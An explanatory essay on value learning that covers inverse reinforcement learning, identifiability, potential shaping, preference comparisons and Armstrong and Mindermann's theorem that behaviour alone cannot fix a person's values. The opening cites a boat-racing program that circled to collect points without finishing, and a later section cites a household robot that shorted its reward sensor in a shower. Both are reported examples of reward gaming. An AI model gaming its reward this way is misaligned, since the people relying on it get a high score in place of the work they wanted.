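# Is value learning impossible in theory but doable in practice?

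## What value learning is and what the claim says

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to have a machine infer what a person wants, in a form the machine can act on, from what that person does, says or chooses. The usual alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down. This works in chess, where the programmer can score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and every other position as 0, but it often fails elsewhere, even in simple games. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a program never finished the course because it had found a way to collect a high score by crashing round in circles (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*).

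Suppose a man sets his alarm for half past six, presses the snooze button three times every weekday, and then runs for his bus without breakfast. A home assistant controls the alarm and is meant to serve him, so it has to infer what he wants. Perhaps he wants the extra sleep more than the breakfast, in which case the assistant should leave the alarm alone. Perhaps he wants the breakfast more, but at half past six the near future outweighs everything else, in which case he might be grateful for an alarm without a snooze button. Psychologists call the second pattern hyperbolic discounting, in which people mark down the value of later things more steeply than is plausibly rational. A recording of his mornings would look the same either way. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), the host Daniel Filan and the researcher Rohin Shah agreed that to find out what people are trying to do, a machine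 also has to find out how they are trying to do it.

### Basic terms

A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. The man's policy includes his snoozing on weekdays, what he does on the morning of a holiday flight, and what he would do in situations he will never face.

A reward function is a numerical score for states and actions that stands for what an agent wants. Suppose that his gives 0.1 to each press of the snooze button and 0.5 to breakfast. Three presses without breakfast then come to 0.3, and getting up at once comes to 0.5. Regret is how much value is lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as

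$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

where π is the policy, R the reward function and s the state in which the agent starts. The last term is the total reward to expect from following π, and the term before it is the total to expect from the best possible policy. The man's regret is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a morning. If each press were worth 0.2 to him, three would come to 0.6, more than the breakfast, and his regret would be zero. An assistant that took away his snooze button would then cost him 0.1 every morning, so regret also puts a figure on the harm of a misreading.

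Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives the reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that scores well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. Copying the behaviour would be easier, but a machine that copied the man's mornings would also copy his missed breakfasts. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward function is also a compact statement of preferences that carries over to another agent, even one whose circumstances differ somewhat.

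Preference learning means inferring a reward function from a person's comparisons between options. In the most familiar case, chatbots, evaluators compare answers. Developers then train a network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. *Distributional Preference Learning*, a paper on this method, gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples and highlights hidden context, which is information that affects the evaluators' judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive.

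Both methods need some account of human error. The common one is noisy rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often but make random errors. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so a person picks an option worth one unit more than the only alternative about 73 per cent of the time, and one worth two units more about 88 per cent of the time. With two options, this is the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns comparisons into scores and which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. Noisy rationality accounts well for occasional slips but badly for habits. If the man snoozes every weekday, the model implies that he prefers snoozing, because random errors would not recur so regularly. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, in their textbook *Machine Learning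 from Human Preferences* (2025), treat knowing when such a model fails as no less important than knowing when it works.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, biases included, a planner. A planner-reward pair is one explanation of a policy. The first account of the man's mornings pairs a flawless planner with a reward function that favors sleep, and the second pairs a short-sighted planner with one that favors breakfast.

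A reward function is identifiable when unlimited data, combined with the stated assumptions, would rule out every other reward function. For example, if the designers assume that the man always does what is best by his own values, his snoozing rules out the reward function on which breakfast is worth more, but without any assumptions about his planner, they can't rule out any reward function.

### Alice, Bob and the origin of the phrase

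The phrase "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" comes from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It appears in *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 December 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). Armstrong writes there that he often says this, so the phrase may be older than the post.

Alice comes from an earlier post of his, *Poker example*, for which he credits Xavier O'Rourke. She and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two particular cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can either call, matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the pot.

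She may believe that Bob almost certainly lacks the winning pair because it is very rare, or that he quite likely has it because he has been betting so confidently. She may want money, or she may want to take Bob home and think that he will be more receptive after a victory, in which case she wants to lose as much as she can on this hand.

| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
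| Alice wants money | call | fold |
| Alice wants Bob | fold | call |

If Alice calls, she may want money and expect to win, or want Bob and expect to lose. An observer who sees the call can rule out the other two combinations, but still can't tell what she wants or what she expects.

In the poker post, Armstrong doubted that watching Alice for longer or asking her would be enough. If she mainly wants money, she might still accept Bob as a consolation prize, and if she mainly wants Bob, she might have played hard all evening so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Her answers might be unreliable, because people have strong motives to mislead others about both poker strategy and sexual interest. Giving Alice more actions, such as a further raise, would help to distinguish the four combinations, but a realistic description of her would also have to include more beliefs and motives.

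By December he had partly revised his position, accepting readers' objection that the uncertainty does not really last. An Alice who wants money and an Alice who wants Bob act alike in this one hand, but over a whole life they act differently, for example in how they respond when Bob flirts, what they tell their closest friends, and what they do if they glimpse his cards.

Armstrong answered by introducing a third Alice, who wants Bob but acts exactly as the money-loving Alice does in every possible situation. She rebuffs his advances, assures her friends that she is only there for the winnings, and folds when she glimpses the stronger hand, although all of this works against what she wants. No further observation can distinguish her from the Alice who wants money, because the two never behave differently. Most people would dismiss her by saying that nobody is like that. Armstrong agrees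 that she is not human by our models of what being human means, which is why the title refers to a non-human Alice. But dismissing her for this reason relies on a view about human minds that the observer held before watching her.

The example therefore contains two problems, one much harder than the other. A glimpse of Bob's cards can largely settle whether a human Alice called for money or for love, but no such evidence helps with the third Alice. Armstrong's concession about the easier problem makes the practical half of his claim attractive, because ordinary evidence quickly narrows the possibilities once an observer considers only recognisably human minds.

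### The argument in six premises

Armstrong gives the argument in a few sentences. Set out in full, it needs six premises:

1. Behaviour does not fix values. Complete knowledge of what a person does in every situation still leaves open what that person wants.
2. Preferring simple explanations does not fix them either.
3. People read one another's wants through assumptions that they share.
4. These readings agree with one another, and are right, often enough to be of use.
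5. Engineers can give the assumptions to a machine without first solving the problem in principle.
6. The assumptions stay good enough in the situations where the machine will act.

The first two make up "impossible in theory", and Armstrong and Mindermann defend both. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) summarised their paper when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted it in 2018. According to the summary, if a person might have any values and any biases, more than one pairing of the two explains the person's behaviour, and a machine that favours simpler pairings will settle on simple but incorrect ones. In one such pairing, the man with the alarm clock wants nothing and just carries out a routine. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairings degenerate, meaning that they fit all the behaviour but no one would accept them as an account of what someone wants.

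The third premise follows from the first two and the observation that people judge what others want and often agree in those judgments. The proof applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must be adding assumptions of their own to the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what someone wants, or what counts as a mistake, that observation cannot supply.

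The support is weaker from the fourth premise on. For that premise, the December post says that people commonly agree that somebody is angry, or that drinking impairs rationality, and that this agreement, though imperfect, is much better than random. But agreement doesn't show that their judgments are right, since people who share an assumption can share a mistake.

The fifth premise drew the sharpest objection in the comments under the post. A machine would have to learn the shared assumptions from people, and one commenter argued that this is no easier than learning what people want, because the same proof applies. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier and conceded that he had phrased the point poorly, but he did not think the task was impossible. He hoped to solve it with white-box access, meaning knowledge of an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *Figuring out what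 Alice wants, part I*, he had already begun to sketch algorithms that produce the same actions but to which people would ascribe different wants.

The post does not state the sixth premise, but its conclusion depends on it. People learned to read one another in familiar circumstances, and a capable machine may act in unfamiliar ones. How much this matters depends on the task. Narrow value learning means learning what a person wants in a limited task while correction is still possible, so a mistake may do little harm. Ambitious value learning means learning a person's values well enough to optimise the world by them without further correction, so a mistake might be permanent. Armstrong also mentions that someone has to resolve the contradictions among human values, a task that none of the six premises covers. He thought this messy but doable.

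The first two premises don't count against the other four. Someone who fully accepts the proofs can still think value learning is feasible, as Armstrong does, or think it is hopeless because they reject the fifth premise.

### Three senses of "impossible"

In Armstrong's phrase, "impossible" means only that values cannot be identified without assumptions, which is what the proofs concern. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the machine is given the person's entire policy and the environment in which the person acts, so it can predict every action perfectly and more observation would add nothing. Even then, the person's values remain unidentified. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise. Similarly, a suitable assumption can make it possible to identify the person's values, or at least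 narrow the possibilities.

A task may also be impossible because nobody could gather enough data or computing power for it. The proofs leave this open, since they assume the machine has all the data it could use. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah also leaves it open, asking whether the task could succeed given unlimited computation and every conceivable observation, including observations of people in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives. Shah lists practical problems that these assumptions let him ignore: a machine may act on its estimate before the estimate has settled, it may meet situations unlike those it learned from, or its learning procedure may get stuck on a poor answer. Supplying the missing assumptions would solve none of these problems, so the claim that value learning is doable in practice also requires showing that they can be overcome.

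The third sense is that there may be no fact to learn. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, another forum post, starts from the point that a machine needs at least a definition of human values to converge on them. One familiar candidate is a utility function, a single scale on which a person ranks all outcomes. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, one of which is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. According to the RLHF Book, the preferences that developers collect for training chatbots meet essentially none of these conditions, because they drift during and after collection, vary with context and framing, and can be circular in complex cases. Shah's reply to this kind of doubt is that one could in theory rank all possible courses of action, take the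 best, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. A commenter answered that "best" is itself a value word, and no clearer than the "true utility function" it was meant to replace.

The proofs do not establish this third sense either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and ask whether an observer can recover it. In the comments under his December post, Armstrong goes further than his own theorem. He writes that human values do not exist in the world for a machine to learn, but that people's models of one another's values do exist and are part of the definition of human values. If he is right, the fourth premise changes its meaning, because an account of what someone wants could no longer be correct by matching a reward function hidden inside that person.

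## What behaviour leaves open when the person is assumed rational

Behaviour does not determine a person's values, even when the observer knows the planner exactly. If a person always does what is best by their own values, and the observer knows this and has unlimited data, many reward functions still fit the behaviour. This ambiguity is milder than the one unknown biases create, because the remaining reward functions agree on a great deal and the theorems describe exactly where they differ.

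The simplest case is a constant reward. If every state and action scores zero, all policies are equally good, so anything a person does is optimal, as Ng and Russell noted in 2000. A search for a reward function that makes the behaviour optimal therefore always succeeds, even if the result is worthless. Later methods add a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of these rules guarantees finding the true reward function.

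Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided the problem in two in *Towards resolving unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2016). Representational unidentifiability arises because different numbers can express the same preferences. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice. Experimental unidentifiability, the only kind that better data can resolve, arises because the observer has seen the person in too few environments to distinguish reward functions that lead to the same choices there but different choices elsewhere.

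### Potential shaping

Two reward functions can differ by much more than a constant or a change of scale and still lead to the same choices. The best-known way to construct such a pair is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward function R to

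$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where a is the action, s′ is the state in which it ends, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Every move now earns the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole journey these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can alter. States in which the journey ends have a potential of zero.

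Suppose γ is 0.9 and a traveller at A can either go straight to the goal for a reward of 0.5, or go through B for a reward of 0 on the first move and 1 on the second. The route through B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the traveller takes it. Now suppose Φ(B) is 5 and every other potential is 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A straight to the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
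| B to the goal | 1 | −4 |

The route through B is now worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before, and the choice is unchanged. But the two columns give very different accounts of what the traveller wants. In the first, B is just a place on the way to something good, whereas in the second the traveller is delighted to reach B and hates to leave it.

The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose a machine has learned the shaped rewards and stores them by state and action only, so that its entry for setting off towards B is 4.5. Then someone rebuilds the road so that the move towards B ends at the goal instead. This move now earns 0 under the original rewards, so the traveller should go straight to the goal for 0.5. The machine still sets off towards B, with a regret of 0.5, because it compares 0.5 with the old entry of 4.5, which includes 0.9 × 5 for arriving at B even though the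 move no longer leads there.

Storing rewards by the state in which a move ends would not solve the problem, because on the old road the move towards B never ended at the goal. Skalse and colleagues show that a learner can give such an impossible transition any reward without contradicting the data. If the machine could apply the formula afresh to the rebuilt road, the move towards B would score 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and it would choose correctly. Potential shaping in this full form preserves the optimal policies in every environment. But the machine cannot apply the formula, because it has no way to determine which potential its rewards contain.

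### The theorem for noisily rational people

The choices of a traveller who never errs show only that the route through B is worth more than the direct one, while those of a noisily rational traveller also show how much more. If the exponential rule from the previous section is applied to the long-run value of each action, a gap of 0.4 means the traveller chooses B about 60 per cent of the time, so an observer can calculate the gap from how often the traveller chooses B.

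Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch settled what such an observer can learn in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, the economists Magnac and Thesmar had already proved an equivalent result for their own models of choice in 2002. The theorem concerns an agent that earns a bonus for varying its choices, which leads it to follow the exponential rule. It holds the environment and the discount factor fixed. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ then produce the same policy if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

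$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

for every state and action, where 𝔼 stands for the average over the states in which the action may end. (Kang writes the right-hand side with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because Φ can be any bounded function.)

Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action at a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the exponential rule depends only on the differences between actions at that state, so shaping leaves the policy unchanged. The version of the result that Rolland and colleagues give makes it clearer that no other change to the reward does this. For any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy, so one number per state stays free. With 100 states and four actions in each, the observer is trying to work out 400 rewards, and 100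 numbers stay free however long the observation lasts.

The logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities is a reward function that always fits their behaviour, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In the example, it gives −0.51 for setting off towards B, −0.91 for going straight to the goal and 0 for the only move from B. This amounts to claiming that the traveller wants to do whatever they usually do. Even so, it correctly puts the gap between the two routes at 0.4. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. When either changes, the guarantee generally fails. On the rebuilt road, the logarithms still favour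 the move towards B.

More observations of the same kind do not determine the numbers that behaviour leaves free. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and find that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. That is fast, but their measure counts errors in the weights only to the extent that they affect behaviour, so it leaves out errors in the free numbers.

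### Several environments, discount factors or experts

A second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose the observer also watches the noisily rational traveller on the rebuilt road. There the traveller goes straight to the goal about 62 per cent of the time, so the direct move must be worth 0.5 more than the move towards B. On the old road, the whole route through B was worth 0.4 more than the direct one. The onward move from B must therefore be worth (0.5 + 0.4) / 0.9 = 1, which rules out the shaped figure of −4. The observer could instead watch a less patient traveller on the old road, with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. This traveller would choose each route half the time, which also implies a reward of 1 for the move from B. The observer still couldn't tell whether the same amount had been added to the rewards for both moves from A, but that could never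 affect a choice.

Cao and his co-authors stated a general condition under which experts' behaviour in two environments determines their shared reward function up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues showed how to check it by calculation. Each expert's behaviour gives an expression for the reward with one unknown value for each of the |S| states. Because the experts share a reward function, the two expressions must be equal, which gives a set of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of those equations are independent. In each of 100 randomly generated trials with 18 states and five actions, 35 equations were independent, as required. On a grid of 100 squares, two environments that differed only in how often a move did not go as intended were enough to identify the reward function up to a constant, and so was a single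 environment with two discount factors. Amin and Singh had earlier let the observer choose the environments, and also recovered the reward function up to a constant.

But for some environments no number of experts is enough. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any setting with an exogenous variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather or the stock market. A person may like sunshine, but because they can't bring it about, that preference doesn't affect their choices. In a standard model of a firm's investment, where productivity rises and falls by itself, two environments with 400 states gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. The calculation succeeded only after the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's sales, its remaining capital and its investment.

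Economists more often remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state. Kang's example is a study of bus maintenance whose model fixes the payoff of replacing an engine in advance. The behaviour then determines the remaining rewards, but a false assumption fits the behaviour as well as a true one. If the observer assumes that the direct move from A and the onward move from B are both worth 0, the inferred reward for the move towards B is 0.4, and the machine again goes wrong on the rebuilt road. Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method, is instead meant to separate the reward from the potential by training one network to distinguish the expert's moves from an imitator's. Kang shows that this works only under narrow conditions, including that the reward depends on the state alone and that each action's outcome is certain.

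### What comparisons add

Comparisons between options can reveal more about rewards than behaviour can, because an evaluator can judge part of a journey separately from the rest. Suppose someone asks the noisily rational traveller to compare the single move from A to B with the single move from A to the goal, and the traveller judges each move by the reward it brings. The traveller would prefer the move to B about 38 per cent of the time under the original rewards (0 against 0.5) and 98 per cent of the time under the shaped rewards (4.5 against 0.5). Asking the question many times would therefore show which of the two sets of rewards the traveller has.

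Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a noisily rational evaluator compares every pair of possible fragments, of any length, the comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If the evaluator compares only whole journeys from the starting states, the comparisons again determine the reward only up to potential shaping, with potentials that are equal at all the starting states. Perfectly consistent answers would carry less information than noisy ones, since they show which fragment is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

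In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt that people judge a fragment by its total reward. They describe a car speeding towards a brick wall and another that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first has lost nothing yet, so its total is higher, but most people would presumably prefer the second. They propose that people instead judge a fragment by the regret of its decisions.

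They then ask which model would let unlimited comparisons recover a reward function with the right optimal policies. This is a weaker demand than fixing the reward function itself. The regret model always meets it, and the total-reward model fails in three circumstances:

- The answers contain no noise. Take a safe option worth 0 and an even gamble between winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, and with a prize of 9 it would not be, but a consistent evaluator ranks the three outcomes in the same order either way.
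- The task can end sooner or later depending on what the agent does. Adding a constant to every reward then matters. If each step towards a goal costs 1, the best policy is to hurry, and if each step earns 1, it is never to arrive. Comparisons between fragments of equal length cannot distinguish the two.
- The fragments are one step long and the discount factor is unknown. According to Knox and colleagues, the best-known work on training language models uses such fragments.

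These failures are consistent with the favourable theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which assumes noisy answers, a known discount factor and fragments of every length, including the empty one. But they show how much the theorem depends on an ideal set of questions. In experiments on small grids where the task could end early, Knox and colleagues found that learning from total reward failed catastrophically unless they added a makeshift correction.

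Under the regret model, the comparison in the example no longer reveals the shaping. The move to B has no regret and the direct move has a regret of 0.4, so an evaluator prefers the move to B 60 per cent of the time under both the original and the shaped rewards. The comparison therefore adds nothing to what behaviour had already shown. Knox and colleagues also collected people's preferences on a simulated delivery task, and the regret model predicted those preferences better than the total-reward model did. If it also describes people better in general, comparisons identify good policies more reliably than the total-reward model implies, but they reveal less about the underlying rewards.

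### When the ambiguity does harm

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues formalise this. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a source would produce if R were the true reward function, and let g(R) be what the user wants to compute from R. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In other words, the ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the user the same result. For planning a route on the old road, the original rewards, the shaped ones and the logarithms are interchangeable.

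When they applied this test to a range of sources, most were enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. The exception was comparisons without noise, for the reason the gamble illustrates. The sources are no longer enough when the environment changes. Suppose rewards may depend on where a move ends. If the new environment changes where a move leads, a reward function can give that move any average reward and still fit all the old behaviour. This result covers optimal and noisily rational behaviour, and it applies even to small changes, such as going from a simulator to a real robot.

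This is a worst case, though. Rolland and colleagues show that observing experts in several environments can be enough to find an optimal policy in a new one, even when the reward function remains unidentified. This works if watching another expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible reward functions further. In a grid world with wind as an exogenous variable, the reward function was never identifiable. But any reward function that fitted the behaviour of four experts under different winds produced an optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

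Real applications fall on both sides of this line. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's answers before and after training on human preferences, and infer a reward function that accounts for the change. They grant that many reward functions would account for it, but say they need only one that does so faithfully. In their setting, the remaining ambiguity is an equal amount added to the reward of every answer to the same prompt, which cannot change how those answers rank. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the inferred rewards and the true ones.

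Traffic planners need to predict how drivers will respond to a toll or a closure. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on route and activity choice, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward function which reproduces today's journeys may fail to predict this, and they find little evidence from actual interventions. Potential shaping is probably not the main cause of this failure. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that if an intervention only removes options, and the remaining moves lead where they did before, every reward function that fits the old behaviour predicts the same new behaviour. Tran and colleagues point to other causes, such as congestion and routes that were never open to the driver, which a flexible model can wrongly represent as preferences. These are errors in the assumed model of choice, which the theorems in this section take to be correct.

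When the planner is known, then, under-determination is a manageable engineering problem in most narrow tasks. The designers can keep the machine in the environment where it learned, or gather behaviour from varied environments and check the equations. Ambitious value learning is harder to protect from under-determination, because a machine that optimises the world may gain control over things that people have never been able to influence, and people's behaviour doesn't reveal their preferences about these exogenous variables. The designers could still ask people to compare a sunny day with a wet one, and the answers would fill the gap to the extent that they fit the model the machine assumes.

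## Why unknown biases leave every reward function possible

The theorems in the previous section assume that the observer knows the planner. With real people, the observer has to infer the planner and the reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour then rules out no reward function, so watching the person in more environments no longer helps.

A woman exercises every morning when she could stay in bed, and eats cake every evening when she could skip it. Most people would guess that she wants to be healthy and has a weakness for cake. One planner-reward pair that fits this guess has a reward function that gives 0.6 to exercise, −0.4 to cake, and 0 to staying in bed or skipping the cake. Its planner picks the better action in the morning but always picks the cake in the evening, whatever its reward. Her usual day is then worth 0.2, and a day of exercise without cake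 would be worth 0.6, so her regret is 0.4 a day.

### The theorem and its proof

In Armstrong and Mindermann's formal version, a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of state and action, a policy π assigns one action to every state, and a planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies. The pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. The policy depends only on the current state, but this loses little generality, because a state can include everything that has happened so far.

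Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so it returns π for R. The second part only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. It works because the definition of a planner allows any function, however absurd as an account of a human mind.

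Suppose someone claims that the woman cares only about avoiding exercise. A planner that always returns "exercise, then cake" makes this claim consistent with everything she does, so no observation of her can refute it. Observation can only refute a claim about her goal combined with a claim about her planner. For example, she can't both care only about avoiding exercise and be rational, because a rational person with that goal would stay in bed.

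*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an early version of the paper, illustrates this with an experiment in which a program inferred both the tastes and the biases of simulated people choosing where to eat. The program did well, but its designers had allowed only six planners, none of which worked against its own aims. Even so, the program could sometimes infer only that either the person's choices were very noisy or the person failed to foresee their own temptations.

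### Five readings of one day

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that an observer can construct from any policy. In the first, the planner is indifferent, meaning it returns that policy for every reward function, and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. In the third, the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

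The same reversal works on any pair of planner p and reward function R. Define the negative of p by −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(−(−R)) = p(R), the original policy, so (−p, −R) is compatible with any behaviour that (p, R) is compatible with. Reversing the sensible reading of the woman's day gives a woman who wants to lie in bed and eat cake, does the opposite of what she wants in the morning, and eats the cake by habit.

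The table lists the five readings. Staying in bed and skipping the cake score 0 in all of them. The last column shows the value lost per day if a machine plans her day by that row's reading but the sensible reading is true.

| Reading | Exercise | Cake | How she chooses | Best day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | the same whatever the rewards | any | 0 to 1 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | highest reward | exercise, cake | 0.4 |
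| Reversed greedy | −1 | −1 | lowest reward | bed, no cake | 0.6 |
| Sensible | 0.6 | −0.4 | higher reward in the morning, always cake in the evening | exercise, no cake | 0 |
| Reversed sensible | −0.6 | 0.4 | lower reward in the morning, always cake in the evening | bed, cake | 1 |

All five predict her behaviour perfectly, yet the four with non-zero rewards each make a different one of her four possible days the best. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses this gap in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is strictly higher for the planner-reward pair than for the policy. An observer who thought the five readings equally likely would still have about 2.3 bits of uncertainty after learning everything about what the woman does, and watching her for longer could not reduce it.

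The problem also arises for agents much simpler than a person. In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it keeps pressing another. The switch may act like coercive brain surgery and stop the agent from doing what it wants. It may instead free the agent from annoying social obligations so that it can do what it wants, or it may change which button gives the agent pleasure. The observer knows the agent's whole program, but nothing in it supports one of these descriptions over the others.

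### How much a machine could lose

A machine acting for the woman might give up on finding her reward function and look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. No such policy exists. For any policy π,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function. By Theorem 1, that reward function is compatible with the woman's behaviour, so knowing her behaviour doesn't lower the bound.

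The proof combines a reward function with its opposite. Let R give 1 each to exercise and cake, and −1 each to staying in bed and skipping the cake. The best day is then worth 2 and the worst −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. No other reward function allows a larger regret, since each of the two decisions can add at most 2 to it. If the machine's plan is worth v under R, it is worth −v under −R, where the best day is again worth 2. The plan's regret is therefore 2 − v under R and 2 + v under −R. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more.

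Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for machines whose reward signal may be false. In one of its examples, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any corruption is possible, the robot has no reason to bake cakes instead, because the reward for cakes may be the false one. In the woman's case, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor, because it stands between what she wants and what the machine observes.

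The bound doesn't measure how likely the worst case is. It also applies to every policy, including leaving the woman alone, which loses 4 a day if she wants the opposite of everything she does. The safest assistant by this standard tosses a coin before each decision, because its expected loss is never more than 2 a day. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar case with two states, where one is valuable but the machine has no information about which. It can do no better than alternate between them, and so loses half the attainable value either way. Nobody would want an assistant that made decisions by tossing coins, so the bound is a better argument against judging policies by their worst case over all reward functions than against value learning.

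Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They conclude that researchers should specify how the two are related. Limiting the number of states in which the signal could be false was not enough for two natural designs for a learning machine, which could still come close to the maximum regret. A machine with richer data, such as rewards it can check from other states, can sometimes overcome systematic sensory errors completely.

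NIPS (2018), the conference now called NeurIPS, published the reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. One reviewer saw little novelty in the bound, because the planner plays the same role in it as the corruption does in the earlier theorem. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their result about simplicity more.

### Why a preference for short descriptions fails

One could object that the degenerate readings are contrived and that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, should rule them out. Armstrong at first thought this might work.

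To test the idea, he and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as the list of results. An observer who applies Occam's razor in this form typically halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit of complexity.

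Applying the planner to the reward function yields the woman's policy, so any explanation of her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information beyond the policy, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible.

To make "almost nothing" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann define six basic operations:

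| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner | the pair of that planner and zero reward |
| f₂ | a reward function | the pair of the greedy planner and that reward function |
| f₃ | a planner-reward pair | the policy that the pair generates |
| f₄ | a planner-reward pair | the same pair with both halves reversed |
| f₅ | a policy | the indifferent planner for that policy |
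| f₆ | a policy | the reward function that gives 1 for following that policy |

Combining these operations turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one. For example, f₃ works out the woman's timetable from the sensible reading of her day, f₅ turns the timetable into a planner that ignores rewards, and f₁ adds the zero reward, which gives the indifferent pair. Applying f₃, f₆ and f₂ in that order produces the greedy pair, and applying f₄ afterwards reverses that pair. Counting f₄ on its own, this makes four composite operations, F₁ to F₄.

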